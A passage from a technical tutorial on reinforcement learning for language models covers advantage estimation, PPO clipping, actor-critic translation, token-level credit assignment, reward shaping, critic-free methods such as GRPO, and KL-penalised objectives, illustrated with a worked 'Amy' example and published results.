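δ<sub>t</sub> = r<sub>t</sub> + γV(s<sub>t+1</sub>) − V(s<sub>t</sub>)

Here r<sub>t</sub> is the reward for the token, and γ is a discount factor that makes later rewards count for less. If the only reward is a classifier score at the end and there is no discounting (γ = 1), the error for every token but the last is the next forecast minus the current one. For the last token, the error is the classifier's score minus the current forecast.

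Suppose the generator continues the Amy prompt with three tokens, "definitely help her". In this new set of invented numbers, the critic forecasts 0.50 before "definitely", 0.55 before "help" and 0.90 before "her", and the classifier gives the finished text 0.92. The TD errors are then

- "definitely": 0.55 − 0.50 = 0.05
- "help": 0.90 − 0.55 = 0.35
- "her": 0.92 − 0.90 = 0.02

These errors could serve directly as advantages. Each token would then get credit only for the immediate change in the forecast, and "help" would get by far the most. This estimate has low variance, but it depends heavily on the critic's accuracy. If the critic wrongly forecast 0.70 before "her" instead of 0.90, the advantage of "help" would fall from 0.35 to 0.15.

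Alternatively, the advantage of each token could be the final score minus the forecast before that token. For "help", this gives 0.92 − 0.55 = 0.37, whatever the critic forecasts before "her". The estimate is unbiased even with a poor critic, but it varies with the random choice of every later token.

Generalised advantage estimation (GAE), the method that Schulman and colleagues proposed, covers these two options and everything between them. It adds up the TD errors from the current token to the end, with weights that shrink at each step:

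A<sub>t</sub> = δ<sub>t</sub> + γλδ<sub>t+1</sub> + (γλ)<sup>2</sup>δ<sub>t+2</sub> + …

The parameter λ lies between 0 and 1. At λ = 0, the advantage is just the token's own TD error. At λ = 1 and γ = 1, the intermediate forecasts cancel, so the advantage is the final score minus the forecast before the token. A program can calculate the advantages backwards from the end, since each one equals δ<sub>t</sub> plus γλ times the next. With λ = 0.95, "her" gets 0.02, "help" gets 0.35 + 0.95 × 0.02 = 0.369, and "definitely" gets 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.369 = 0.401.

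| Token | Forecast before it | Advantage, λ = 0 | Advantage, λ = 0.95 | Advantage, λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| definitely | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.401 | 0.42 |
| help | 0.55 | 0.35 | 0.369 | 0.37 |
| her | 0.90 | 0.02 | 0.020 | 0.02 |

The token with the largest advantage is "help" at λ = 0 but "definitely" at λ = 0.95 and λ = 1, with the switch at about λ = 0.86. "Definitely" barely changed the forecast, but at high λ it also gets credit for the good choice of "help" that followed. In other samples the generator may write "definitely stay home", and "definitely" will then get a negative advantage. If the critic is accurate, the estimates for "definitely" average out across samples to 0.05, its true advantage. The 0.42 in this sample is therefore mostly noise, but it is still better than plain REINFORCE, which would multiply the update for all three tokens by 0.92.

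Schulman and colleagues tested GAE on balancing a pole and on simulated robots that learned to walk or stand up. The best λ was usually between 0.9 and 0.99, and λ = 0 performed poorly because of its bias. On the standing task, 0.96 and 1 did about equally well. They also note that a discount γ below 1 adds bias even with a perfect critic, whereas λ below 1 adds it only if the critic is inaccurate.

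These results are a weak guide to the best λ for text. The robots received a reward every hundredth of a second, for example for moving forward, but a generator may get a single score after hundreds of tokens. With λ = 0.95, the TD error at the last token has a weight of only about 0.006 in the advantage of a token 100 places earlier, so the classifier's score affects the advantages of early tokens almost entirely through the critic's forecasts.

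### PPO: reusing a batch of texts

Each update makes the generator slightly different from the one that produced the samples, so REINFORCE and A2C generate new samples before the next update. This is wasteful because generating and scoring texts takes a lot of computation. But repeating the update on the same samples can change the generator so much that its performance collapses.

Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, introduced PPO to make several updates from one batch safer. PPO compares each token's current probability with its probability when the generator wrote the batch:

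ρ<sub>t</sub> = π<sub>new</sub>(a<sub>t</sub> | s<sub>t</sub>) / π<sub>old</sub>(a<sub>t</sub> | s<sub>t</sub>)

This ratio starts at 1. Maximising ρ<sub>t</sub>A<sub>t</sub> raises the probability of tokens with a positive advantage and lowers that of tokens with a negative one. PPO limits the gain from doing so by maximising the average of

min(ρ<sub>t</sub>A<sub>t</sub>, clip(ρ<sub>t</sub>, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) A<sub>t</sub>)

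The clip function replaces any ratio outside the range with the nearest endpoint. With ε = 0.2, the range runs from 0.8 to 1.2.

Suppose "help" had probability 0.20 when the generator wrote the batch, and GAE gives it an advantage of 0.369. As its probability rises to 0.24, the objective rises from 0.369 to 0.443. Above 0.24 the objective stays at 0.443, so training on this token no longer raises its probability. For a token with a negative advantage, the objective stops changing once the probability has fallen by a fifth.

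Taking the minimum lets training correct changes in the wrong direction. These can happen because all tokens share the generator's parameters, so an update for one token can change the probability of another. If the probability of "help" fell to 0.10, the ratio would be 0.5 and the unclipped term would be about 0.18. The clipped term would be about 0.30 and flat, so it would provide no gradient to correct the mistake. The minimum is the unclipped term, so training still pushes the probability back up.

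Schulman and colleagues compared versions of the objective on seven simulated robot tasks, scaling the scores so that a random policy got 0 and the best result on each task got 1. Clipping at ε = 0.2 gave an average score of 0.82. The best version that replaced clipping with a penalty on divergence from the previous policy scored 0.74, and the version with neither scored −0.39. That average is negative because of one task, in which a two-legged "half cheetah" learns to run, so it overstates the harm on a typical task.

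"Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms" also compared PPO with A2C and ACER, another actor-critic algorithm, on 49 Atari games. PPO had the highest average reward over the whole of training in 30 games, ACER in 18 and A2C in one. Over the last 100 rounds of play, ACER led in 28 games and PPO in 19. PPO therefore learned faster than ACER but did not usually end up better. Part of PPO's appeal was that it needs only a small change to an ordinary policy gradient program.

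A full PPO update also includes the critic's squared error and can include an entropy bonus. If the actor and critic share parameters, the developer has to choose how to weight each part. *Clipping-Free Policy Optimization for Large Language Models* (2026), which proposes a replacement for clipping, describes standard PPO as using a learned value function with GAE. Clipping only limits the change that each batch encourages, so many small changes can still take a generator far from its starting point. Language-model training usually adds a KL penalty for that reason.

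### A critic that knows the right answer

Bahdanau and colleagues applied actor-critic training to machine translation, with BLEU as the reward in place of human labels. The actor reads a German sentence, for example, and writes an English one. The critic reads the human reference translation and follows the actor's output token by token. The critic can use the reference because only the actor is needed after training.

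Their critic forecasts Q for every word in the vocabulary at each step, rather than a single V. The actor's update can then use all of these forecasts:

Σ<sub>t</sub> Σ<sub>a</sub> Q(s<sub>t</sub>, a) ∇π(a | s<sub>t</sub>)

REINFORCE learns only about the tokens in the sample, but this update also changes the probabilities of other words the actor could have written. In one example, the reference translation is "and there's one I want to talk about", and the actor writes "tell" where the reference has "talk". At that point the critic gives "talk" its highest forecast, 3.717, so training can make "talk" more probable without sampling it. The forecasts can exceed 1 because the reward is BLEU multiplied by the length of the reference. The drawback is that the update is biased, because it relies entirely on the critic's forecasts.

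During the critic's pre-training on the frozen actor's translations, its TD error typically grows at first and then slowly declines. Bahdanau and colleagues found that they could stop shortly after it stopped growing. The main loop then repeats four steps:

1. A slowly changing copy of the actor writes a translation.
2. A slowly changing copy of the critic, the target critic, calculates a target for each token: the token's reward plus the average forecast for the next token, weighted by the copied actor's probabilities.
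3. The critic moves its forecasts towards these targets, and the actor updates its probabilities using the critic's forecasts.
4. Both copies move a small step towards the current actor and critic.

The method uses a target critic because the critic learns from its own forecasts. If the same network supplied both the forecast and the target, every update would also move the target, and errors could compound. In the ablation study, where the researchers changed one part of the method at a time, the default setup moved the target critic 0.1% of the way towards the current critic after each update and reached 23.16 BLEU on validation data. Moving it 10% of the way still gave 22.80, but when the target critic copied the current critic completely after each update, training failed and BLEU fell to 8.14. Removing the slow copy of the actor lowered BLEU by only 0.28 points.

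Another safeguard deals with rare words. The vocabulary contained 22,822 English words, and the critic gets direct feedback only on those that the actor writes. Its forecasts for the others can be far too high, which would teach the actor to use irrelevant words. Bahdanau and colleagues therefore add a weighted penalty to the critic's loss, based on the sum of squared differences between each word's forecast and the average over the vocabulary. This pulls all forecasts towards the average unless the samples provide evidence of a difference. Validation BLEU was 20.55 without the penalty and between 23.10 and 23.16 with penalty weights from one in a million to one in a thousand.

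Training the critic on the actual rewards that followed each token, instead of on the target critic's forecasts, gave a score of only 16.36. Schulman and colleagues had noticed no difference between training their robots' critics on final returns and training them on a mixture of returns and forecasts. The tasks and critics differ too much to identify the cause, but one reason may be that a critic with a separate output for every word must learn far more from each noisy return than a critic with a single output.

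The following table gives test results for two translation datasets. IWSLT 2014 contains about 153,000 German-English sentence pairs, and WMT14 contains more than 12 million English-French pairs. Greedy search picks the most probable word at each step, while beam search keeps several partial translations and compares them.

| Training | IWSLT 2014, greedy | IWSLT 2014, beam | WMT14, greedy | WMT14, beam |
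|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum likelihood | 19.33 | 21.46 | 29.33 | 30.71 |
| REINFORCE, simple baseline | 20.92 | 21.35 | – | – |
| REINFORCE, critic as baseline | 22.24 | 22.58 | 29.83 | 30.37 |
| Actor-critic | 21.66 | 22.45 | 30.85 | 31.13 |

On WMT14, both reinforcement learning methods kept a maximum-likelihood term in the objective, so the gain from 29.33 to 30.85 came from combining reinforcement learning with maximum-likelihood training. Bahdanau and colleagues found that the actor's probabilities sometimes became nearly 0 or 1, which left almost no gradient, and that adding the maximum-likelihood term helped.

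The critic was useful on both datasets, but the best way to use it differed. On the smaller dataset, REINFORCE did slightly better when it kept the actual score and used the critic only as a baseline. On the larger one, full actor-critic training did clearly better. Bahdanau and colleagues suggest that REINFORCE's noisier gradients improved its test result on the small dataset by keeping the model from overfitting. Their spelling-correction experiments, which had practically unlimited data, support this. Actor-critic training made fewer errors than REINFORCE with the critic in three of four settings and was nearly equal in the fourth.

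The gains also shrink with beam search, to 0.99 points on IWSLT 2014 and 0.42 on WMT14. Part of the gain from reinforcement learning apparently came from avoiding mistakes that a better search would also avoid.

### Learning from simulated human ratings

A reference translation is a large advantage, and a generator completing the Amy prompt doesn't have one. *Reinforcement Learning for Bandit Neural Machine Translation with Simulated Human Feedback* (Nguyen, Daumé and Boyd-Graber, 2017) trains a translation system without reference translations. The system writes one translation of each sentence and receives one rating for it, with no rewards along the way.

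They first tried the critic of Bahdanau and colleagues but got no reasonable results, which they attribute to the lack of references and of rewards for individual tokens. The lack of references was probably the larger problem, because the original system lost only 0.55 BLEU points when it received its whole reward at the end instead of token by token.

Switching to A2C solved the problem. The A2C critic predicts one value, V, for each unfinished translation, instead of one for each of the 50,000 words in the vocabulary. It learns by reducing the squared difference between V and the final rating. The advantage is the final rating minus V, the same as GAE with λ = 1. Rare words cause less trouble because V averages over the possible next words and gives the rare ones very little weight.

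Nguyen and colleagues trained German-English and Chinese-English models on transcripts of TED talks, then trained them further with A2C in one pass through about 165,000 sentences in each language. The simulated rating was a sentence's BLEU score between 0 and 1. For comparison, they trained the same starting models on the reference translations of those sentences, using ordinary supervised learning.

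A2C improved the German-English model's rating by 2.82 points and the Chinese-English model's by 1.08, while supervised training added less than 0.4 to either. On unseen sentences, scored by BLEU over the whole test set, A2C gained 1.82 and 0.86 points, compared with 1.48 and 1.18 for supervised training. With weaker starting models, A2C again improved the rating far more than supervised training did, but supervised training's gains on unseen sentences were more than twice A2C's. A2C was therefore very good at raising the rating it trained on, but those increases only partly reflected better translation.

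The researchers then distorted the ratings in three ways to imitate people:

- **Coarse ratings.** People often choose from a few grades, so the program rounded each score to one of a limited number of levels.
- **Noisy ratings.** People disagree, so the program added random noise to each score. The amount came from real ratings of 7,200 sentences, in which a translation with an average of 50 out of 100 could easily get anything from 20 to 80 from one person. The noise was smaller for very good and very bad translations.
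- **Skewed ratings.** Some people are harsh and others generous, so the program raised each score to a power. A power above 1 lowers the scores, and a power below 1 raises them.

Coarse ratings with six or more levels did no harm. With only two levels, 0 and 1, the models still gained at least one point. This is encouraging for hard labels from a classifier, although a BLEU score rounded to 0 or 1 is a more consistent label than a moral judgement.

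Training on skewed ratings kept at least 90% of the original gain in most settings. Subtracting the critic's forecasts from the ratings removes much of the harshness or generosity, as it does the arbitrary constants in preference scores. Raising ratings to the fourth power caused the largest loss, 35% of the gain for Chinese-English. It turns 0.3 into 0.008 and 0.4 into 0.026, leaving almost no difference between them.

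Noise reduced the gain the most. Noise with a fifth of the variance in the human data had no visible effect, but noise with the full human variance reduced the gain by about 30%. The gain fell quickly as the noise increased further, though the models still improved on their starting point.

A method that tolerates this noise may not tolerate a classifier's mistakes. The program drew new noise for every rating, so errors in opposite directions tended to cancel. A frozen classifier makes the same mistake every time it scores the same text, and an accurate critic will learn to predict that mistake as part of the score. Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that real rating errors, unlike their simulated ones, probably depend on the sentence.

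Kreutzer, Uyheng and Riezler (2018), in *Reliability and Learnability of Human Bandit Feedback for Sequence-to-Sequence Reinforcement Learning*, replaced the simulation with ratings from sixteen university students, who scored 800 German-English translations on a five-point scale. They trained a model to predict these ratings, adding extra examples scored automatically, and used its predictions as rewards for new translations. They then trained the translation model with REINFORCE, using a running average of past rewards as the baseline instead of a critic. Its BLEU score rose from 27.0 to 28.1.

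Inconsistency in the human ratings made surprisingly little difference. The students agreed only weakly with one another, but training the reward model on automatic scores for the same 800 translations instead of their ratings led to almost the same result, 28.2. Scoring every new translation directly against its reference gave 32.5. The main limitation was therefore how well the reward model scored unrated translations. A better critic would not have fixed that, because it would only have predicted the same flawed rewards more accurately.

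## Dividing one score among many words

The classifier scores a finished text, but the generator produces that text one token at a time. Suppose the generator completes the Amy prompt with "offer to drive her there, unless she has annoyed me again". The classifier gives this version 0.40, although it gave the plain offer 0.95. Training should make the last clause less probable without making the offer less probable, but the score doesn't indicate which words lowered it. Researchers call this the credit assignment problem.

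An accurate critic can infer which words raised or lowered the score. Its forecast of the final score stays high up to "there" and drops at "unless", and generalised advantage estimation turns the drop into a negative advantage. However, the critic has to learn to make these forecasts from the same single scores. Developers can give it more information by running the classifier on unfinished texts, or by having people or another model label the words responsible for the score.

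### Rewarding each change in the score

Bahdanau and colleagues calculated the BLEU score of every prefix (the text up to a given token) and rewarded each token with the change it made. A classifier can take the place of BLEU. With invented scores, and several tokens grouped together to save space, the Amy example looks like this:

| Text so far | Classifier score | Reward for the new words |
|---|---|---|
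| I should | 0.50 | – |
| … offer | 0.60 | 0.10 |
| … to drive her there | 0.95 | 0.35 |
| … unless she has annoyed me again | 0.40 | −0.55 |

The rewards now identify the clause that did the damage. They add up to −0.10, which is the final score minus the score of the prompt alone. This holds for any text. If C(s) is the classifier's score, s<sub>1</sub> the prompt and s<sub>T+1</sub> the finished text of T tokens, then

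Σ<sub>t</sub> [C(s<sub>t+1</sub>) − C(s<sub>t</sub>)] = C(s<sub>T+1</sub>) − C(s<sub>1</sub>)

Every score in between is added once and subtracted once, so these scores cancel. The remaining C(s<sub>1</sub>) is the same for all completions of a prompt. The completion with the highest score therefore still earns the highest total, and the best policy doesn't change.

This is a case of potential-based shaping, which adds γΦ(s<sub>t+1</sub>) − Φ(s<sub>t</sub>) to the reward for each token. The potential Φ can be any function of the text so far, and γ is the discount factor. According to *Meta-Learned Reward Shaping for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), the guarantee that this addition leaves the best policy unchanged comes from Ng, Harada and Russell (1999). In the Amy example, Φ is the classifier's score for an unfinished text and zero for a finished one, and the last token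 still receives the ordinary final score. *What Makes a Social Agent's Interactions Effective?* (2026) applies the method to conversation turns instead of tokens, and the last turn receives the overall reward minus the credit already given to earlier turns.

The guarantee holds even for a useless potential, because it concerns the best policy and not how fast training finds it. Shaping subtracts Φ(s) from both the value of a text and the value of each possible next token, so the true advantages stay the same, and shaping would add nothing if the critic were perfect. *RED* (2024) uses this invariance argument to justify token-level rewards derived from an existing reward model.

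Shaping helps while the critic is still poor. With shaping and no discounting, a critic that predicts zero for every prefix produces the same temporal-difference errors as an unshaped critic that predicts the classifier's score for each prefix. Shaping in effect gives the critic a first guess, which can be good or bad.

How well score changes assign credit to each word depends on how the classifier scores incomplete texts. Rashid, Wu and colleagues (2024) prove in *A Critical Look At Tokenwise Reward-Guided Text Generation* that a reward model trained only on pairs of complete texts can give incomplete ones any score, because the training loss never involves them. In their extreme example, every incomplete text scores zero and only the finished text gets a real score. The score change is then zero until the last token, which gets all the credit. A real network need not behave this badly,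 but nothing in its training prevents it.

Their remedy is to train the reward model on prefixes too, assuming that the beginning of the preferred text is better than the beginning of the other. This is often false for a particular pair, since a bad answer can start well. With enough data, though, the difference between two prefix scores reflects how often texts with the first beginning are preferred to texts with the second.

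These scores still differ from a critic's forecasts because they depend on how the texts in the dataset continue, not on how the current generator would continue them. *Towards Cost-Effective Reward Guided Text Generation* (2025) proposes another target, the score of the best possible completion. Under this target, "I should stay" should get a high score because "with her until the plane leaves" could follow, even if the generator nearly always writes "home and watch television".

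### A toxicity score after every sentence

In *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training*, Wu, Hu and colleagues (2023) compared one reward per text with one reward per sentence. They used PPO to train GPT-2 large on RealToxicityPrompts, with Perspective as the classifier. In one version, the last token received one minus the toxicity of the whole text. In the other, they queried Perspective after every sentence and rewarded the fall in toxicity since the previous sentence. Without discounting, the two rewards have the same total apart from a constant, so they favour the same texts and differ only in timing.

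For the toxicity figures below, Wu and colleagues took the highest toxicity score among four samples for each prompt and averaged these scores over the prompts. They used perplexity as a rough measure of fluency. It is lower when a larger model, GPT-2 XL, gives the text a higher probability.

| Generator | Toxicity | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 large before training | 0.192 | 9.58 |
| One reward per text | 0.130 | 11.75 |
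| One reward per sentence | 0.081 | 9.77 |

Sentence-level rewards cut toxicity by 58%, compared with 32% for a single reward, and hardly affected perplexity. They also reduced toxicity in far fewer training steps, but required more calls to Perspective for each text.

Wu and colleagues searched the same range of settings for both versions and chose those that gave similar perplexity, which led to a KL penalty weight of 0.3 for the single reward and 0.1 for sentence rewards. They found that a weaker penalty lowers toxicity, so this difference may explain part of the gap. But a weaker penalty also tends to raise perplexity, and the generator with sentence rewards had the lower perplexity, so the penalty is unlikely to explain the whole result.

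Perspective supplied the reward and also scored the results, so I would worry more about the evaluation if this were a claim about harm rather than about Perspective scores.

The texts were also at most 48 tokens long, enough for only two or three sentences. The experiment therefore tested replacing one reward per text with a few, which is much coarser than crediting each word.

### Asking which words earned the score

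People can mark the faulty words directly. In a second experiment, on answering questions from Wikipedia passages, Wu and colleagues had crowd workers highlight the errors in each answer. Two workers seldom agreed on exactly where an error began and ended, but they agreed in 83% of cases on whether part of a sentence was irrelevant, repetitive or incoherent, and in 92% on whether a sentence contained a false or unverifiable claim. Separate reward models learned to detect these errors and gave rewards at the end of each part or sentence. In both automatic and human evaluation, the generator trained with these rewards made fewer errors of every type than one trained on preferences between whole answers.

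In *Beyond Sparse Rewards*, Cao, Shu and colleagues (2024) instead used a language model to identify which parts of a text were responsible for its score. They call this model a critic, but unlike the critic in actor-critic training, it reads the finished text, makes no forecasts and stays frozen. PPO still has its own value function. The language model's prompt contains a description of the task, a few examples, the generator's text and optionally the score. Each token in the spans it picks out receives a small reward or penalty on top of the final score.

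For detoxification, GPT-3.5 marked spans in the output of GPT-2 large, and Perspective again supplied the final score. Cao and colleagues sampled 25 continuations of each of 10,000 harmless prompts and counted how often at least one was toxic. The rate was 52.0% for the original GPT-2, 4.4% for PPO with the final score alone, and 0.7% with the marked spans. Perplexity was 11.72 with the spans and 14.27 with the final score alone. They took the PPO figures from earlier work, so differences in training may explain some of the gap. In a separate test with Llama 2, which marked its own output, the rate was 12.5% for PPO and 3.7% with the spans. Under the conditions used by Wu and colleagues, average toxicity was 0.050 with the spans and 0.081 with sentence rewards.

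When Cao and colleagues gave the extra rewards to a similar proportion of tokens chosen at random, training did not improve, so it matters which tokens the language model marks. A generator trained only on the marked spans also outperformed one trained only on Perspective's final score. The language model apparently added information of its own about toxic language as well as dividing up Perspective's score. Marking takes extra computation, but with Llama 2 the method outperformed PPO when both used the same total computation.

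Perspective also scored these results. The best independent evidence comes from the summarization experiment, where five hired raters compared 200 samples and preferred the method to plain PPO for coverage, coherence and factual accuracy.

Rewards for marked spans don't cancel out when summed over a text, so they can change which text earns the highest total reward. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) warns that repeated bonuses can favour longer sequences. In Cao and colleagues' sentiment experiment, each token in a positive span earned 0.2, so ten extra tokens of praise could offset a classifier score of −2. The generator's word pairs were at least as varied as with plain PPO, which suggests that it did not simply repeat praise.

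### Steering a frozen generator

A critic that can forecast the score of an unfinished text can also guide the writing itself. In CriticControl, a method from Kim, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Critic-Guided Decoding for Controlled Text Generation*, the generator stays frozen and only the critic learns, from a classifier's scores for many varied texts that the generator writes. When the generator is in use, the method multiplies the probability of each candidate token by a ratio of forecasts:

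new probability = old probability × V(text with the token) / V(text without it)

In the Amy example with two completions, the probability of the offer rises from 0.30 to 0.30 × 0.95 / 0.355 = 0.80, and the probability of staying home falls from 0.70 to 0.70 × 0.10 / 0.355 = 0.20.

If the score is the probability that a text is acceptable, this is Bayes' rule, and the generator writes as it would if it kept only acceptable texts. Reinforcement learning with no KL penalty would keep pushing the probability of the offer towards 1. CriticControl raises it only to 0.80, and a developer who wanted stronger control would have to change the formula.

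In practice, Kim and colleagues adjust the probabilities of only the ten most likely tokens at each step. Unlike PPO's critic, which is needed only during training, their critic must run whenever the generator is used. But one frozen generator can work with different critics for different purposes.

For detoxification, CriticControl's critic was trained on a classifier built from Jigsaw's labels, and Perspective was used only for grading. The rate of toxic output fell from 52.0% to 8.1%, while perplexity rose from 11.31 to 17.02. For positive film reviews, the original generator produced positive texts 57% of the time, compared with 90% with CriticControl, 94% with PPO and 99% with both.

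The sentiment figures come from the same type of classifier as the reward, trained on the same collection of reviews. Human annotators saw a much smaller difference. Comparing 200 pairs of texts, they judged CriticControl's text more positive in 41% of pairs and the original generator's in 36%, with the rest tied.

### Doing without a critic

A critic that evaluates every token must match the generator in capacity and roughly doubles memory and computation, according to *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026). It can also become unstable when the only reward comes at the end of the text. A baseline for the whole prompt is much easier to get, because the generator can supply it by writing more texts for the same prompt.

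One possible baseline is the score of an extra completion that the generator writes by always choosing the most probable token, which is called greedy decoding. A sampled text then gets a positive advantage if it scores higher than the greedy completion. Another option is the leave-one-out average, used in the method RLOO. The generator samples several answers to a prompt, and the baseline for each is the average score of the others.

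GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization) compares each answer with the whole group, including itself, and divides by the standard deviation of the group's scores:

A<sub>i</sub> = (r<sub>i</sub> − mean(r)) / std(r)

Suppose the generator writes four answers to the Amy prompt, with an average score of 0.60 and a standard deviation of 0.322. Suppose also that its greedy completion is the evening at home, which scores 0.10. The advantages are then:

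| Answer | Score | Greedy baseline | Leave-one-out | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| offer to drive her there | 0.95 | 0.85 | 0.47 | 1.09 |
| ask when her flight leaves | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.27 | 0.62 |
| tell her to call a taxi | 0.55 | 0.45 | −0.07 | −0.16 |
| stay home and watch television | 0.10 | 0.00 | −0.67 | −1.55 |

The greedy baseline is so low here that no answer gets a negative advantage. It is still unbiased, but it reduces noise less than a baseline near the average would. The other two methods encourage the same answers. Before the division, GRPO's advantages are exactly three quarters of the leave-one-out ones, so including an answer in its own baseline only makes the update smaller.

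Dividing by the standard deviation has a larger effect. If two answers scored 0.90 and two scored 0.91, GRPO would give them advantages of −1 and 1, as if the difference mattered as much as the one between helping Amy and ignoring her. With a classifier reward, a difference that small may just be classifier error. Wei, Pu and colleagues (2026), in *To Critic Or Not To Critic*, note that the division can give too much weight to uninformative groups, especially when scores are continuous. The variant Dr. GRPO omits the division. If all four answers get the same score, as often happens with hard labels, every advantage is zero and the generator learns nothing from the prompt.

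GRPO otherwise works much like PPO, including the clipping, but it typically gives every token in a completion the same advantage, as *Value-Gradient Hypothesis of RL for LLMs* (2026) explains. In "offer to drive her there, unless she has annoyed me again", the offer and the insulting condition would get the same advantage. GRPO therefore doesn't assign separate credit to each token in a sample and, like REINFORCE, relies on many samples for the errors in credit to cancel.

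### When a critic is worth its cost

Wei and colleagues compared PPO and GRPO in more than 1,200 training runs, 96 of them with language models. They explain the results by how closely an update points in the direction of the true policy gradient. The expected closeness, measured by the cosine of the angle between them, is approximately

c / √(1 + ν/B)

where B is the number of texts in the batch, ν measures the noise, and c is the closeness that an unlimited batch would reach. A critic lowers ν, but its errors can also lower c, and a larger batch only removes noise.

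In an invented example, PPO has c = 0.8 and ν = 500, while GRPO has c = 1 and ν = 2,000. PPO's update is closer with 100 texts per batch (0.33 against 0.22), but GRPO's is closer with 10,000 (0.91 against 0.78). The two methods are equal at about 2,170 texts.

The experiments followed this pattern, and critics were worth the extra computation when the computing budget was small. On mathematics problems, with a model of 3 billion parameters, PPO generally led when batches were small. Once batches reached 1,024 texts, GRPO overtook the version of PPO that relied most on its critic's intermediate forecasts, but only matched the two versions that relied on them less. On long tasks in a computer terminal, GRPO matched PPO at 2,048, the largest batch tested, but each setting had only one training run.

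Like the translation critic of Bahdanau and colleagues, these critics received information that the generator did not. On the mathematics problems, this included the correct answer and a solution. Without such information, a critic for a moral or toxicity task might make larger errors and lose its advantage sooner.

### Critics that reason before they forecast

Part of the case for bringing critics back is that they can be built better. *Start Classifying* (2026) treats the forecast as a classification problem instead of fitting a single number by regression. In *Bringing Value Models Back*, Shan, Zhong and colleagues (2026) go further and have the critic write out its reasoning before it gives a forecast, a method they call Generative Actor-Critic (GenAC).

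An ordinary critic reads the text and produces a number in one pass through the network, which limits how many computations it can do one after another. Shan and colleagues cite results from complexity theory showing that some value functions need more sequential steps than one pass allows. A critic can take more steps by writing out its reasoning. The results cover specially constructed problems, so they do not prove that forecasting scores for ordinary text requires these extra steps.

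Their experiments give more direct support. They trained critics with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters to predict how often a fixed generator would solve a math problem from a partial solution. Larger ordinary critics were not reliably more accurate, and their errors varied sharply between runs. Generative critics were more accurate than ordinary ones at every size, and larger ones were more accurate. When picking the best of eight possible next steps, an ordinary critic was right 20.4% of the time and a generative one 33.2%, compared with 12.5% for guessing.

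The generative critic takes the problem, the partial solution, and the generator's size and recent success rate, and gives a score from 0 to 10. It scores segments of about 120 tokens rather than every token. It needs training for this task, because even GPT-5, which has little information about how this generator tends to continue, made poor forecasts from a prompt alone.

Shan and colleagues then trained an 8-billion-parameter generator with each method and tested it on six sets of mathematics problems. The table gives average accuracy and the resources used by each training step relative to PPO. VC-PPO is a version of PPO with a pretrained ordinary critic.

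| Method | Average accuracy, main run | Average over three runs | Relative cost per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 50.22% | 49.96% | 0.6 |
| VC-PPO | 50.39% | 50.85% | 1.0 |
| GenAC | 51.90% | – | 2.1 |

GenAC scored 1.68 points higher than GRPO in the main run, and most of that lead comes from two of the six problem sets. There was only one GenAC run, and it scored 0.67 points higher than the best VC-PPO run, which reached 51.23%. Including the critic's initial training, GenAC used about 4.5 times as much computation as GRPO. Shan and colleagues did not try to minimise the computation, and they estimate that longer segments and less critic training would reduce it considerably.

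They also point out that a critic is safer than a model that gives extra rewards for parts of a text. GenAC uses its critic's forecasts only as a baseline, so errors in them add noise but no bias, whereas a wrong reward for part of a text changes which texts training favours.

All the GenAC training runs used mathematics problems, where a program can check the final answer and a single mistake can ruin a solution. Moral and toxicity classifiers give less reliable scores than such a program. The texts in the detoxification experiments were also at most 48 tokens long, shorter than one GenAC segment, so a generative critic would have almost no separate parts to divide the score among.

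## Keeping the generator close to its starting point

A good critic helps the generator reach high classifier scores sooner, but people wouldn't want to use the generator with the highest average score. If "offer to drive her there" scores slightly higher than every other completion of the Amy prompt, that generator writes it every time. The classifier scores one text at a time, so repetition across texts doesn't affect its scores. It also learned only to predict moral or toxicity labels, so an ungrammatical string of kind words may score as well as a proper sentence.

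Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, call this problem distribution collapse and argue that a better classifier would not fix it. Even if the reward matched human preferences perfectly and training explored every possible text, the optimal generator would write only the top-scoring one. They cite studies that observed degraded text in translation, summarisation, story generation, dialogue and code. They concede that people may want only the single best translation or summary, but reply that a full distribution also shows how uncertain the model is, and that the single most probable output is often poor.

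A hard label gives every accepted text the same score of 1, so the reward does not favor variety. Dymetman (2026) points out in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* that any generator that writes only accepted texts has an average score of 1, whether it repeats one sentence or writes many different ones.

### The penalised objective

The usual remedy is to deduct a penalty for moving away from the reference model. Let π(y) again be the generator's probability of writing completion y, and π<sub>ref</sub>(y) the reference model's. The KL divergence between them is

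KL(π ‖ π<sub>ref</sub>) = Σ<sub>y</sub> π(y) log[π(y) / π<sub>ref</sub>(y)]

It is zero if the two models give every text the same probability and positive otherwise. Training then maximises

J(π) = E[R(y)] − β KL(π ‖ π<sub>ref</sub>)

where R(y) is the reward and β sets the price of moving away. According to Lambert, most implementations of reinforcement learning from human feedback use this penalty as of 2026.

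As with the policy gradient, the program estimates the penalty from samples, subtracting β log[π(y) / π<sub>ref</sub>(y)] from the reward of each sampled completion. This quantity is a sum over tokens, so the program can apply each token's share of the penalty to that token, which it can't do with the classifier's score. *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL* (2025) found that several ways of writing the penalty as a loss function do not give the intended gradient.

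The best possible generator under this objective has a simple formula. Writing both terms of J as one sum gives

J(π) = −β Σ<sub>y</sub> π(y) log[π(y) / (π<sub>ref</sub>(y) e<sup>R(y)/β</sup>)]

The expression in the inner brackets would be a probability distribution if it summed to 1. Dividing it by its sum, Z = Σ<sub>y</sub> π<sub>ref</sub>(y) e<sup>R(y)/β</sup>, makes it one:

π\*(y) = π<sub>ref</sub>(y) e<sup>R(y)/β</sup> / Z

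Substituting this into J gives

J(π) = β log Z − β KL(π ‖ π\*)

The first term doesn't depend on the generator, and the second is at most zero, with equality only if π = π\*, so π\* is the unique optimum. Under π\*, each text's probability is its reference probability times a factor that grows with the reward, rescaled so that the probabilities sum to 1. Gibberish that the reference model almost never writes stays rare unless its reward is far higher than that of ordinary text.

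### The optimum as Bayes' rule

With log p as the reward and β = 1, the factor e<sup>R/β</sup> is just p, the classifier's probability that the text is acceptable. The optimum is then

π\*(y) = π<sub>ref</sub>(y) p(y) / Z

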